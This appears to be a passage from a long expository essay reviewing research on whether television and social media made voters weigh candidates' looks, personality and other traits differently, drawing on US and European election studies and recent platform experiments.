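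In *Thin-Slice Forecasts of Gubernatorial Elections* (2009), Daniel Benjamin and Jesse Shapiro tested something closer to what a television viewer sees. They showed people short clips of debates between candidates for governor, with normal sound, muffled sound or no sound. People who heard nothing were the best at predicting the winner. This suggests that much of what predicts an election is visible, but it doesn't show that voters ignored what the candidates said. People who could hear the debate may have favoured whoever shared their own political views, which are a poor guide to how another state will vote.

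### Heavy viewers who know little about politics

The face studies did not measure television viewing, but Gabriel Lenz and Chappell Lawson studied the two together. They reasoned that people vote on a candidate's looks only if they have seen the candidate and know little else about the choice. Looks should therefore matter most to people who watch a lot of television and know little about politics.

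Lenz and Lawson took ratings of the candidates from an earlier experiment by Charles Ballew and Todorov. A few weeks before the 2006 elections, 64 students had looked at pairs of black-and-white photographs and said which face seemed more competent. The researchers discarded a student's judgment of any race in which the student recognised a candidate. Lenz and Lawson combined the ratings with a national survey of about 36,500 people, roughly half of whom had answered questions about the television they had watched in the past week. The survey also had enough factual questions to make a 21-item scale of political knowledge. The analysis covered 35 races for governor and 29 for the Senate.

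The main figures are for the Senate and show how much a candidate's vote share rose when 10 more raters in every 100 thought the candidate looked more competent.

| Voters' political knowledge | Little or no television | Average viewing | Most television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.8 points | 2 points | 4.8 points |
| Middle half | 0.8 points | 1 point | 1.3 points |

A gain of 4.8 points is about as large as the advantage incumbents had in US House elections. Advantages of 10 points in appearance were also common, since the typical spread between races was about 20 points. Heavy viewing added almost nothing among better-informed people. Races for governor showed the same pattern with smaller effects. *Halo Effects and the Attractiveness Premium in Perceptions of Political Expertise* cites this study and an Australian one by Amy King and Andrew Leigh as evidence that faces predict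 votes best among people who pay little attention to politics.

The figure of 4.8 is for the extreme case of someone who had watched all nine types of programme in the survey every day for a week, which is the top of a viewing scale from 0 to 1. Three quarters of people scored 0.44 or less. Linear interpolation between the published figures gives an effect of about 2.6 points at 0.44.

The article's figures also don't match the model that Lenz and Lawson say produced them, which has a combined control for the quality of the candidates. In that model, the effect on the least informed quarter is −0.16 + 0.48 × viewing, which gives 3.2 points for the heaviest viewers, about zero for average viewers and slightly less than zero for people who watched nothing. The size of the effect at each level of viewing is therefore uncertain. The increase from the lowest level of viewing to the highest is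 more consistent, at 4 points in the published figures and 4.8 in the formula.

Before any adjustment, a Senate candidate's 10-point advantage in appearance went with a gain of about 4 points among the least informed people who watched less television than average, and 5.5 points among those who watched more. The effect on people who watched little or nothing falls below 1 point only after adjusting for factors such as party loyalty and views on the Iraq war. The effect still increased with viewing after each adjustment that Lenz and Lawson tried, though they used a 10 per cent significance threshold, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent.

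The study does not show that television made voters give more weight to looks. Voters may already have cared about looks but been unable to compare the candidates' appearance until television showed them both. That would be a learning effect, which a one-time survey cannot separate from priming, where television increases the weight itself.

### Do better candidates simply look better?

Good looks might go with other advantages that win votes. A hard-working or well-funded candidate can get a better photograph, and a party may save its most presentable people for the seats it expects to win. Health or ability might even show in the face, so that voters who go by appearance are partly judging those qualities. Research on whether they do show is mixed, and when Lenz and Lawson wrote, nobody had checked whether competent-looking politicians did the job better.

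Lenz and Lawson adjusted for campaign spending, experience in elected office, education, incumbency and an expert forecast made more than a year before the vote. Looks still mattered more among poorly informed people who watched more television. These adjustments could remove too little or too much. For example, if a senator first won office partly because of their looks, adjusting for incumbency removes part of the effect of looks.

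Their more persuasive reply is that looks moved well-informed voters less than others. Lawson argued in MIT News' *Face value* that if voters were rewarding other strengths that tend to go with good looks, well-informed voters, who know more about the candidates' real qualities, should respond to looks at least as much as anyone else. Lenz and Lawson also found no sign that poorly informed people who watched more television responded more to campaign spending, which counts against the idea that the heavy viewers were only reacting to the better-funded candidate's advertisements.

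Some doubts remain because people decide for themselves how much television to watch, and badly informed heavy viewers may differ from badly informed light viewers in ways that the survey missed. Ratings of faces also don't always match election results. Lenz told MIT News that most women candidates do better, relative to men, in ratings of their photographs than at the polls. But the main result held when Lenz and Lawson left out every race with a woman in it.

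Photographs on the ballot offer a more direct test. Susan Banducci and colleagues studied elections to urban development boards in which the ballot paper showed the candidates' pictures and most voters knew little about the candidates. Those whom raters liked best had close to a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the least appealing about 10 per cent. But every voter saw the pictures, so the study had no comparison group, and the more appealing candidates might also have been better in other ways.

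In *Face Value? Experimental Evidence that Candidate Appearance Influences Electoral Choice* (2017), Douglas Ahler, Jack Citrin, Michael Dougal and Gabriel Lenz randomly gave voters ballots with or without photographs of the candidates just before real primary and general elections. Both ballots listed the same candidates, so differences in their records or funding could not explain the results. Adding the photographs increased support for the better-looking candidates. In general elections this happened among voters who knew little about politics, while well-informed voters seemed unaffected. In primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose between candidates, looks influenced even knowledgeable and strongly partisan voters.

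This is the best evidence that looks themselves can win votes. It also suggests that television has no special role, since a printed photograph was enough when people had little else to go on. Television probably contributed by showing the faces of candidates for the Senate or a governorship to millions of people who would not have looked for information about them.

### Candidates on talk shows

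Television also lets candidates show their personalities outside the news. Kennedy and Nixon both appeared on late-night talk shows in 1960, and by 2000 such appearances were almost obligatory. That year George W. Bush and Al Gore, the Republican and Democratic nominees, went on talk shows such as Oprah Winfrey's and David Letterman's. *Talking the Vote* (Baum, 2005) compared the content of entertainment talk shows, political interview programmes and national news, then used the 2000 American National Election Study, a large academic survey, to see how their audiences voted.

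The entertainment shows mentioned parties and issues far less often, according to Wikisum's *Baum*, a set of notes on the article. Hosts and guests made many supportive comments about the candidates and few critical ones. Baum's argument concerns viewers who avoid political news. They know little about the candidates beyond which party each belongs to, so they would normally vote by party alone. A friendly chat with Oprah Winfrey might be the most they ever see of the other party's nominee, and it mostly conveys that the nominee is pleasant.

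The survey results fit the argument. Among people who paid little attention to politics, Republicans who watched many of these shows liked Gore more, Democrats who watched many liked Bush more, and both groups were more likely to vote for the other party's candidate. Among politically attentive people, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. Baum adjusted for party loyalty and other political and demographic differences.

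Liking the other side's candidate is not enough to change most partisan votes. Suppose a Democrat rates Gore 1 on party and 0.5 on likeability, and rates Bush 0 on party. The interview raises the Democrat's rating of Bush's likeability from 0.2 to 0.9. If party has weight w and likeability has weight 1 − w, Bush's lead after the interview is 0.4 × (1 − w) − w, which is positive only when w is below about 0.29. A Democrat who gives party a weight of 0.5 will like Bush after the interview and still vote for Gore. The interview can win over only Democrats whose party loyalty was already weak, unless it also makes party seem less important. The shows might do that by not mentioning parties, but Baum's survey cannot separate this effect from the effect of making Bush more likeable.

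Selection is a problem here too, because people with weak party ties may prefer talk shows to political news, and a Democrat who already liked Bush had more reason to watch him on one. Baum's adjustments reduce this problem but don't remove it. The data also come from one unusually close election in which both candidates worked hard to seem ordinary and friendly. Druckman's students and Lenz and Lawson's heavy viewers could judge looks or manner because they saw the candidates on screen. Baum's talk-show audience also heard much less about party and policy than they would have from the news.

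## Did voters as a whole become more focused on personality in the television era?

Druckman's student viewers, and the poorly informed people in Lenz and Lawson's study who watched a lot of television, seem to have relied on what they saw of the candidates. The personalisation thesis is that voters as a whole became more focused on personality, and many of its supporters think television was one of the main causes.

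Garzia and colleagues argue in *Image that Matters* that television is good at showing people and bad at explaining party programmes, so its political news centres on leaders. Voters without a strong attachment to a party need another basis for their choice, and they see the leaders on the news most evenings.

Several researchers have found evidence that they did. Scott Keeter analysed American election surveys from 1952 to 1980 and concluded that "television has facilitated and encouraged vote choices based on candidates' personality assessments." Anthony Mughan found that leader effects in British elections grew as people used television more for political information. The broadest evidence is in *Leaders without Partisans*, where Garzia and colleagues pooled surveys from 129 parliamentary elections in 14 West European countries between 1961 and 2018 and found that leader effects had grown.

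If television made voters focus more on personality, personality should have mattered more to them as television spread, and it should matter more to people who rely on television than to people who rely on newspapers. American surveys are best for tracking the change over time because they go back to 1952. European surveys cover more countries and are better for comparing the two audiences.

### What Americans say about their candidates

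In 1966 the political scientist Donald Stokes showed that opinions of the candidates did more than anything else to swing the presidential vote between 1952 and 1964. The Republicans won landslides with Dwight Eisenhower, whom most people admired, but lost heavily with Barry Goldwater, whom many did not. Replacing an admired nominee with a distrusted one moves votes even if voters give their opinions of the candidates no more weight than before.

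To find out whether the weight voters give to personality has changed, researchers have used two questions that the American National Election Studies (ANES) asked in every presidential election from 1952 to 2012. Interviewers asked people whether anything about each candidate might make them vote for him, and whether anything might make them vote against him. They wrote down the answers word for word.

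Danny Hayes used these surveys in *Has Television Personalized Voting Behavior?* (2009; abstract on Good Authority) and found that Americans were no more likely to give a candidate's personality as a reason for their vote than they had been in the 1950s and 1960s. Personality did affect votes, but its influence was not significantly larger than half a century earlier. This result held across different statistical models and measures of a candidate's image. Personality's influence may still have grown slightly, but the flat trend in the reasons people gave also suggests little change.

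Wattenberg's *The Declining Relevance of Candidate Personal Attributes in Presidential Elections* (2016) added the 2008 and 2012 elections and found that personality had become less important to voters. "Personal attributes" here covers comments on a candidate's competence, integrity, reliability and charisma, and on background, such as age, religion or appearance.

| Measure | 1952–1980 | 1984–2012 |
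|---|---|---|
| People who mention a candidate's personal attributes | about 80% | falling to just over 60% in 2008 and 2012 |
| People who say something positive about a given candidate's attributes | 40% | 25% |
| People who say something negative | 32% | 28% |
| Average gap between the two candidates, in net positive comments per person | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Correlation between attribute comments and the vote, with party identification held constant | 0.37 | 0.29 |

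Squaring the correlations in the last row shows that, before Ronald Reagan's presidency, comments on personal attributes accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in votes that party identification did not explain, and about 8 per cent afterwards. In a 2016 article for Good Authority, Wattenberg added that the candidate with the better personal ratings won seven of the ten elections from 1952 to 1988, but only two of the next six.

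The timing of the decline does not fit the personalisation thesis well. According to the Roper polls, television became people's main source of news in the mid-1960s. Yet Wattenberg found no clear trend in the correlation from 1952 to 1980, and the share of people mentioning personal attributes was typically about 80 per cent in that period. Television was already spreading by 1952, so the surveys have no measurement from before television. But they cover most of the years in which Americans switched to television for their news, and personality did not become more important to voters in those years.

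Wattenberg attributes the later decline to the growing distance between the parties. In 1952 Eisenhower promised to go to Korea without saying what he would do there, so voters had to judge his military experience and leadership. In 2004 and 2008 the candidates argued about what to do in Iraq. Young people, who grew up with this sharper conflict, talk about personality least. In 2008 eighty-year-olds made on average about 0.9 more comments on the candidates' attributes than twenty-year-olds with the same education and interest in the campaign. If growing up with television made people care more about personality, the twenty-year-olds should have made more of these comments, because they had always had television and the eighty-year-olds grew up before it.

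Americans came to say less about candidates' personal qualities, and less of what they said was about competence. Competence made up 42 per cent of personal comments between 1952 and 1988, 30 per cent after that, and 22 per cent in 2012. In 2008 and 2012 background was the most common topic for the first time, with many people mentioning Barack Obama's race, John McCain's age or Mitt Romney's religion.

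People can only tell an interviewer about reasons they are aware of and willing to admit. Wattenberg concedes that some may think it improper to say they were drawn to a candidate's charisma. Someone influenced by a candidate's face may just describe the candidate as capable. But if television had led many more people to infer competence from faces, mentions of competence should have increased, when in fact they fell. Wattenberg's research assistant also coded the answers for 2008 and 2012, while ANES staff had coded the earlier ones. A difference in coding might exaggerate the most recent drop, but the decline had begun in the 1980s.

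Opinions of the candidates can also affect whether people vote. In ANES data from 1980 to 2020, people who thought well of the Republican nominee's competence and character were consistently more likely to say they had voted. For Democratic nominees, only competence made a difference, and only in some elections. People who saw a large difference between the two candidates were also more likely to vote, and a large difference in competence had a particularly strong effect on those without a party. These figures rely on people's own reports, which overstate turnout, and they start in 1980, too late to show whether television made candidates' traits more important for turnout.

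### Television-centred voters in western Europe

Garzia and colleagues compared audiences instead of decades, sorting about 127,000 respondents by whether they followed politics more often on television or in newspapers. Half were television-centred, 12 per cent newspaper-centred, and the rest used both equally often. The researchers then estimated how strongly three things predicted votes: a rating of each party's leader from 0 to 10, closeness to the party, and distance from it on a left–right scale.

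Leader ratings mattered a great deal to all voters, but more to television-centred ones. In the model that covers all parties, the coefficient for leader ratings is 1.047, and it increases by 0.077 for each unit on the scale from newspapers to television. If a unit is the step from one group to the next, the coefficient is 0.97 for newspaper-centred voters, 1.05 for the balanced group and 1.12 for television-centred voters, so the leader effect is about 16 per cent larger for television-centred voters than for newspaper-centred ones. But according to the article, the estimates are standardised. If the media scale was standardised too, a unit is less than a full step, and the difference is about 25 per cent. This reading fits better with the researchers' observation that ideology outweighs leaders among newspaper-centred voters.

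The coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in a leader's rating roughly triples the odds that a television-centred voter supports that leader's party, and multiplies the odds for a newspaper-centred voter by about 2.4 to 2.6. The effects of party attachment and ideology hardly varied with media habits.

These figures put a rough ceiling on television's effect. If television caused the whole difference, and an entire electorate went from preferring newspapers to preferring television, the leader effect would grow by 16 to 25 per cent. In reality, many people also read a newspaper, and some of the difference probably reflects the kind of person who chooses television.

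Garzia and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out one election, one country and one type of media system at a time, and the difference remained. This rules out one unusual country as the cause, but self-selection could still explain the difference because the surveys questioned each person only once. The television-centred group also includes the roughly 4 per cent of the sample who rarely watch political news and never read it in a newspaper. The researchers had no data on the content of the programmes and newspapers, so they had to assume that television showed more of the leaders than newspapers did.

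Earlier European studies gave mixed results. Guillem Rico found only partial support for a television effect in three Spanish elections, and Christian Elmelund-Præstekær and David Hopmann found none in Danish local elections. Elisabeth Gidengil compared several countries and found that leaders seemed to have less influence on the votes of the heaviest television viewers. She pointed out that a better test would look at people who get their news mainly from television, which is closer to what Garzia and colleagues later did.

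### Familiarity, incumbents and the economy

Television may have helped politicians in office simply by making them familiar. In US House elections, incumbents' advantage grew from 2 or 3 percentage points in the early 1950s to around 8 in the late 1960s. The number of congressional districts with a television station more than doubled in the 15 years after 1952. *The Incumbent in the Living Room* (Prior, 2006) argued that the two trends were connected.

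Local stations needed cheap programmes on public affairs to satisfy the federal broadcasting regulator, and members of Congress could supply them. Congress had its own studio, where in 1955 a member could make a one-minute film for $4.40. Stations put these films into their newscasts. By 1964 about 300 of the 435 House members were regularly using congressional studios, which their challengers could not use.

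Prior used ANES surveys from 1958 to 1970 to compare voters in districts with different numbers of television stations. Among people with eight years of schooling or less, the probability of voting for the incumbent was 0.56 in a district without a station and 0.64 in a district with three. For people with an average education, the number of stations made practically no difference. Less-educated people in districts with more stations also knew more about their incumbent but no more about the challenger. The effect on votes was strongest among people who followed the campaign on television and did not vary with newspaper or radio use.

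Official results showed a similar pattern. Prior estimated that television gave incumbents half a point or less through most of the 1950s, and 2.8 points in 1968. From 1966 to 1970 it accounted for a quarter to a third of the total incumbency advantage, depending on how the total is measured. Districts with many stations were more urban and might have differed in other ways. Prior adjusted for this and for challengers' experience, but acknowledged that it would have been better to follow the same districts before and after they got their first station. Too few districts were suitable for that.

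This is a learning effect. Voters may always have preferred a name they knew, and television made the incumbent's name the familiar one.

Ansolabehere, Snowberg and Snyder (2006), in *Television and the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections*, tested whether television coverage helps incumbents in races for governor and the Senate. Some counties receive their television from a city in another state, whose stations have little reason to cover the county's own governor or senators. If coverage helps incumbents, they should do worse in those counties. The study found that they did not, which the researchers took as evidence that television did not cause the incumbency advantage.

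Prior replied that nobody could verify how much coverage out-of-state stations gave incumbents in the 1950s and 1960s. Incumbents might also have made up for any lack of coverage with advertising, which they could afford more easily than challengers. The two studies also looked at different offices. A House member has more to gain from weekly appearances on the local news than a governor who is already well known, so television could have helped House incumbents without helping governors.

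*Local News, Information, and the Nationalization of U.S. Elections* (Moskowitz, 2021) compared the same kinds of counties in recent years. People who received in-state stations had access to far more television coverage of their governor and senators and knew more about them. They were also substantially more likely to split their ticket, voting for one party for president and another for governor or senator. Local television seems to have made party matter less to their votes. This doesn't necessarily help incumbents, because some people cross party lines to support a governor they have learned about and others to oppose one. If the two groups are about the same size, the incumbent's margin will stay about the same.

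Television also made some voters care more about the economy. Stations opened at different times in different counties, and *Television and Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections* (2021) compares changes in voting in counties that gained a station with changes over the same period in counties that did not. Permanent differences between the counties therefore cannot explain the result. Television stations spent more time on national politicians than local newspapers did, and their arrival made the national economy more important in presidential elections between 1944 and 1964. This evidence that television made voters give more weight to government performance is firmer than any of the survey evidence on personality.

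Television may have changed who voted, too. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), Gentzkow also used the staggered arrival of stations, and found that where television arrived, people read fewer newspapers, listened less to the radio, knew less about politics and were less likely to vote. He estimated that television explains between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. Prior found gains in knowledge mainly among the least educated and no improvement on average, so his results don't necessarily contradict Gentzkow's. If the people who stopped voting had judged candidates differently from those who kept voting, the average weight voters gave each criterion would have shifted even if nobody changed their mind about what mattered.

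### How party loyalty can hide an effect

Americans' votes followed party loyalty more closely later in the television era. *Partisanship and Voting Behavior, 1952-1996* (Bartels) found that the effect of party loyalty on presidential votes increased in each of the six presidential elections from 1976 to 1996, when it was almost 80 per cent greater than in 1972. *The Rise of Negative Partisanship* (Abramowitz, 2020) reports that 91 per cent of people who identified with or leaned towards a party voted for its presidential candidate in 2012, matching the record from 2004. Hayes linked the flat trend in personality voting to this return of partisanship.

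Rising partisanship could have cancelled out an effect of television on the average weight voters give personality. Suppose that 40 of every 100 voters have weak party ties, 60 have strong ones, and all of them give personality a weight of 0.2. Television then raises the weight to 0.35 among those with weak ties, while growing conflict between the parties lowers it to 0.1 among those with strong ties. The average is still (0.4 × 0.35) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.2, so a survey of the whole electorate would show no change even though every voter's weight had changed.

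Partisanship also affects how people see the candidates. Wattenberg found that since 1980, Americans' comments on candidates' personal qualities have increasingly followed party lines. People who like one candidate's character have become more likely to dislike the other's, and the negative correlation between the two ratings strengthened from about −0.26 in 1952–2000 to −0.40 in the next three elections. If a voter thinks well of a candidate's character because of the party label, personality has little influence of its own on the vote.

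This explanation works better for the years after 1980 than for the years before. Between 1952 and 1980, as television spread, party ties loosened, more people split their tickets, and comments on candidates became less partisan. If partisanship had been hiding television's effect, that effect should have been most visible then, but voters did not give personality more weight.

Self-selection could also reconcile the findings. If the voters who had always judged candidates by personality were the most likely to rely on television, then people who relied on television would care more about personality than others, as Keeter found, even if the electorate as a whole had not changed, as Hayes found.

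Self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Takens and colleagues found priming in their Dutch panel. Television most likely had a modest effect on some voters, and self-selection makes it look larger in surveys that interview people only once.

### The United States and parliamentary systems

In western Europe, leader effects did grow among voters as a whole. A simple difference in how fast party identification declined doesn't explain the contrast with America. The foreword to *Leaders without Partisans* reports that the share of Americans who identify with a party fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1952 and 2016. It fell faster in eight of the twelve European countries in the same table and more slowly in the other four. The larger difference is that Americans who still leaned towards a party became more reliable supporters of its candidates.

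In western Europe about three in four eligible voters identified with a party half a century ago, and now only a minority do. Garzia and colleagues found particular growth among people who have no party and also lack the education or interest to follow politics closely, from about a quarter of the electorate in the 1960s to nearly 40 per cent today. In the American studies, television and looks had the most effect on people who knew little about politics. If the same is true in Europe, more people there are now open to television's influence.

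Personality also had more room to grow in importance in Europe. Americans vote for a president, so a candidate's character was already an obvious consideration in 1952. In a parliamentary system, people vote for a party or a local candidate, and the leader of the largest party usually becomes prime minister. European parties have since become more like American ones in some respects, for example by letting members or supporters choose the leader. Emmanuel Macron in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands have run campaigns built around themselves.

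The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. The European studies use ratings of how much people like each leader, and a voter can like a leader for any reason, including policy. Wattenberg counted only comments on personal qualities.

In their foreword, Dalton and Wattenberg quote a woman from Wisconsin as an example of a leader-centred voter in 2016. She identified with no party, relied far more on television than on newspapers and had nothing good to say about either party. Asked what might make her vote for Donald Trump, she said he would be a strong leader, then listed abortion, the military, healthcare, jobs, religious freedom, the Supreme Court, border control and gun rights. A European-style analysis would count her high opinion of Trump towards the leader effect, although nearly all her reasons were about policy. If more voters thought like her, leader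 effects would grow because people associated policies with leaders instead of parties, even though personality mattered no more than before.

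## Which candidate traits did social media reward?

Television producers and newspaper editors decided which politicians their audiences saw. On social media, candidates publish directly to anyone who follows them. Opening an account costs nothing, so an unknown challenger can do it as easily as a senator. Most platforms also use *engagement ranking*, in which software orders each user's feed by how likely that user is to react to a post. A much simplified version of the formula is

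score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a reply × value of a reply).

Suppose a platform ranks posts by giving a like 1 point and a reply 10. A post about housing policy that 3 per cent of users would like and 0.2 per cent would reply to scores 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. An insult that 2 per cent would like and 1 per cent would reply to scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. The insult appears higher in the feed although fewer people would like it, and many of the replies may come from people it annoyed.

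On this reasoning, social media should favour politicians who pick fights or write emotionally. Celebrities should do well because they bring an audience, and newcomers because they no longer need journalists to cover them. Politicians who seem authentic might also benefit, since a phone video from a candidate's kitchen looks less scripted than a press conference.

Researchers have found that social media can bring politicians attention, money and votes, though a gain in one does not necessarily bring the others. They have not shown that social media made voters give any candidate trait more weight. The closest result is about how much weight people give to different policy issues.

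### Insults and attention

The evidence that combative politicians get more attention is strong. In *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026) used a language model to classify 2.2 million public statements by members of the US Congress who took office in January 2023. They separated personal attacks, such as calling an opponent corrupt or stupid, from criticism of policy. On X (formerly Twitter), posts with a personal attack averaged 606 reposts and 2,369 likes, while posts that criticised policy averaged 244 and 760. Members made personal attacks in 1.8 per cent of their posts on X, compared with 0.5 per cent of their speeches in Congress.

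The averages may exaggerate the effect of an insult, because a member with millions of followers gets more likes for any post. But cable news coverage followed a similar pattern. A member who devoted 5 per cent of their statements to personal attacks got about as much coverage as one who devoted 45 per cent to criticising policy. The 25 members who attacked most got more coverage in total than the 75 who attacked least.

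U.S. lawmakers who made more attacks raised about as much money as others. They had won by larger margins, but only because they came from safer seats. In *Insults Get Attention, Not Results, for Some U.S. Lawmakers*, Rovine reports that Lelkes, one of the researchers, concluded that some members "appear to optimize for something different: attention".

The finding on votes is weak evidence that voters rewarded aggression, because the margins came from the 2022 midterm elections, before the members made these statements. The margins can show what sort of seat an aggressive member holds. The data also leave out everyone who lost, so they would not include any candidates whose insults cost them their seats.

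A researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them* concluded instead that partisan attacks are associated with more fundraising. The findings may differ because partisan attacks include many statements that insult nobody personally. The same researcher found that partisan attacks don't win votes.

### Donations to newcomers

Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020), in *Social Media and Political Contributions*, provide the best evidence on cheap entry. They studied 1,834 politicians running for Congress who opened a Twitter account between 2009 and 2014, and compared weekly donations just before and just after each one joined. A politician may join Twitter while stepping up the rest of the campaign, which would raise donations anyway. To deal with this, the researchers measured

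effect of Twitter = rise in donations where Twitter use is high − rise where it is low.

If donations rose by 10 per cent in states where many people used Twitter and by 8 per cent in states where few did, the estimate would be 2 per cent. The effects of the rest of the campaign cancel out if they are the same in both kinds of state. Petrova and colleagues found no sign that campaign spending, television advertising or news coverage jumped by different amounts in the two groups when politicians joined Twitter.

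Over a whole campaign, the estimated difference was 0.7 to 2 per cent of donations for all politicians, and 1 to 3.1 per cent for those who had never won a seat in Congress. Experienced politicians gained almost nothing. The estimates for the month of joining are larger, with a difference in weekly donations of 2.9 per cent in 2009 and 22.8 per cent in 2014, when the gap in Twitter use between the states was wider.

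The extra money came from people who had not given to the politician before, mostly in the same state. House candidates, whom fewer people know, gained more than Senate candidates, and candidates who were not yet on Facebook gained more than those who were. This suggests that people gave to candidates they had just heard of. Prior found the reverse for early television, which made incumbents familiar to less-educated voters.

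These results count against the idea that social media mainly rewards celebrities, at least for donations. Attention was very uneven. In 2018, Barack Obama had more than 100 million Twitter followers and Representative Paul Cook had about 14,000. But a famous politician who joins Twitter has little to tell donors that they don't already know. Petrova and colleagues also found that more informative and more anti-establishment tweets were associated with larger gains, but candidates chose what to tweet, so this is only a correlation.

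Donors are an unusual group of voters. American campaigns have to identify only people who give more than $200 in an election cycle, and the researchers concentrated on donations below $1,000, so they largely missed the smallest donors. *Social Media, Money, and Politics* (2017), a later study of the 2016 congressional elections, found that candidates who posted more often on Facebook and Twitter raised more money. But well-run campaigns may both post more and raise more, and that study had nothing like the comparison between states to check for that.

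### Twitter, Facebook and votes

*The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) estimates Twitter's effect on votes using differences in Twitter use that began with the March 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, where the company promoted itself heavily. Counties where more of the festival's followers joined Twitter that month had more Twitter users for years afterwards. The paper compares them with counties where people had been just as interested in the festival but had joined earlier. The two groups had voted alike in elections as far back as 1924, so later differences in voting probably came from Twitter.

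"The Effect of Social Media on Elections: Evidence from the United States" estimates that a 10 per cent increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's vote share by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. Twitter had no detectable effect on earlier presidential elections or on Republican candidates for Congress, even in the same years. Surveys suggest that independents and moderates switched to the Democratic candidate. Twitter also reduced Trump's vote against other Republicans in the 2016 primaries.

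Of the more than 460 million tweets the researchers collected about the presidential candidates in 2012, 2016 and 2020, far more mentioned Trump than Hillary Clinton or Joe Biden, and those tweets also got far more likes. But tweets about Trump were 70 per cent more likely to lean Democratic than Republican, and on this evidence he lost votes because of Twitter.

Fujiwara and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Trump's own tweets may have put moderates off, or moderates may have read a lot of criticism of him. Either could have worked through learning, if voters found out more about Trump, or through priming, if they came to care more about a president's temperament. County vote totals fit both accounts.

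Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the last six weeks before the election, and offered the others $25 to stay off for one week. The experiment therefore measures the effect of about five extra weeks off the platform.

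Staying off either platform hardly changed people's opinion of Trump or whether they voted. It made them less politically active, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, though they may have believed fewer false stories.

They also became slightly less likely to report voting for Trump. The researchers scored a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0, and the average fell by 0.026, equivalent to 13 of every 1,000 participants switching from Trump to Biden. A gap this large would arise by chance about 15 times in 1,000 if Facebook had no effect. But the researchers tested many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and the result narrowly missed their threshold for significance after they adjusted for this.

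If the estimate is right, Facebook helped Trump in 2020 while Twitter hurt him. Adena and colleagues found something similar for German radio, whose effect on the Nazi vote reversed when the broadcasts changed sides. Since opinions of Trump hardly changed, a change in how much weight voters gave each criterion could explain the Facebook result, but the result is too uncertain to support that explanation.

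The participants in the deactivation experiment were also self-selected. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and most ignored the invitation. Paying one person to leave Facebook doesn't change how that person's friends, newspapers or candidates behave, so the experiment could not capture any effect social media has on politics as a whole, such as a party nominating someone because they were famous online.

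Paid advertising on the platforms seems to have had little effect either. According to a Cato Institute brief on another study by Allcott and colleagues, an extra $1,000 of Facebook and Instagram advertising brought a party at most 30 net votes and $2,208 in contributions in 2020. Earlier research estimated that television advertising brings about 6 votes per $1,000, so the online adverts could have been good value, but their true effect may be well below 30 votes.

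### Influencers and podcasts in 2024

By 2024 about 37 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly got news from people who make videos for a living, according to a Pew survey. The Democrats invited more than 200 such creators to their convention. During Trump's victory speech, Dana White, the head of the martial arts company UFC, thanked several podcasters and streamers, including Joe Rogan.

Views, likes and comments show interest in a video. An article from Columbia Business School points out that campaigns need to persuade people and get them to vote, and that nobody knew how well creators could get their followers to act. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested this with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. Between August and December 2024, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube.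 One group got creators who made mostly political videos with a progressive slant. Another got creators who usually covered subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally raised a progressive cause. A placebo group got creators who almost never mentioned politics.

Recommendations alone had a modest effect on what people watched. The researchers therefore focused on participants they also paid $20 every two weeks for correct answers to a quiz about the creators' non-political content. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

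People who followed either kind of progressive creator moved left on policy, by about 0.1 standard deviations relative to the placebo group. The mostly political creators had more effect on opinions of the parties, and their followers were several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Neither kind affected turnout. Part of the gap arose because the placebo group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes led its members to spend more time on social media when right-wing content was doing well.

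The researchers think their estimates may be a minimum, since people who choose a creator themselves probably feel closer to that creator than people paid to follow one. But payment also made participants watch much more than they would have on a recommendation alone, so the estimates may be too high for a campaign that simply hires influencers. Some of the researchers also help run the programme that trained many of the creators, although only the academics on the team had access to the data.

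The mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as the political ones did, with far fewer political videos, and their followers rated them as more informative and trustworthy. The trait that mattered here was the trustworthiness of the messenger, such as a cook or a comedian. These results don't show how much people valued warmth or fame in a candidate.

The experiment is also a poor guide to podcasts, because most of its creators made no more than 20 minutes of video a week, while a podcast interview can last for hours. The closest parallel is the talk-show appearances from 2000 that Baum studied, which seem to have made politically inattentive people like the other party's nominee more. Podcasts might do the same, but a large audience isn't evidence that they do, because many listeners may already support the guest.

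### Did voters' criteria change?

A 2023 field experiment on X came closest to measuring a change in the weight voters give different criteria. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed and one that an algorithm selected and ranked. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The margin of error runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Their party loyalty did not change.

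Priorities resemble the weights voters give to different criteria, so a change in priorities could change how people vote. But the researchers asked people which issues were important, not how they would vote.

Another possible explanation for the result follows Lenz's argument about priming. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the feed affected views on the criminal investigations into Trump mainly among his more loyal supporters. If it affected priorities in the same way, it may have taught Republicans what their side was talking about without changing any votes. Either way, the effect concerned policy, and the experiment did not test whether the ranked feed made people care more about a candidate's personality.

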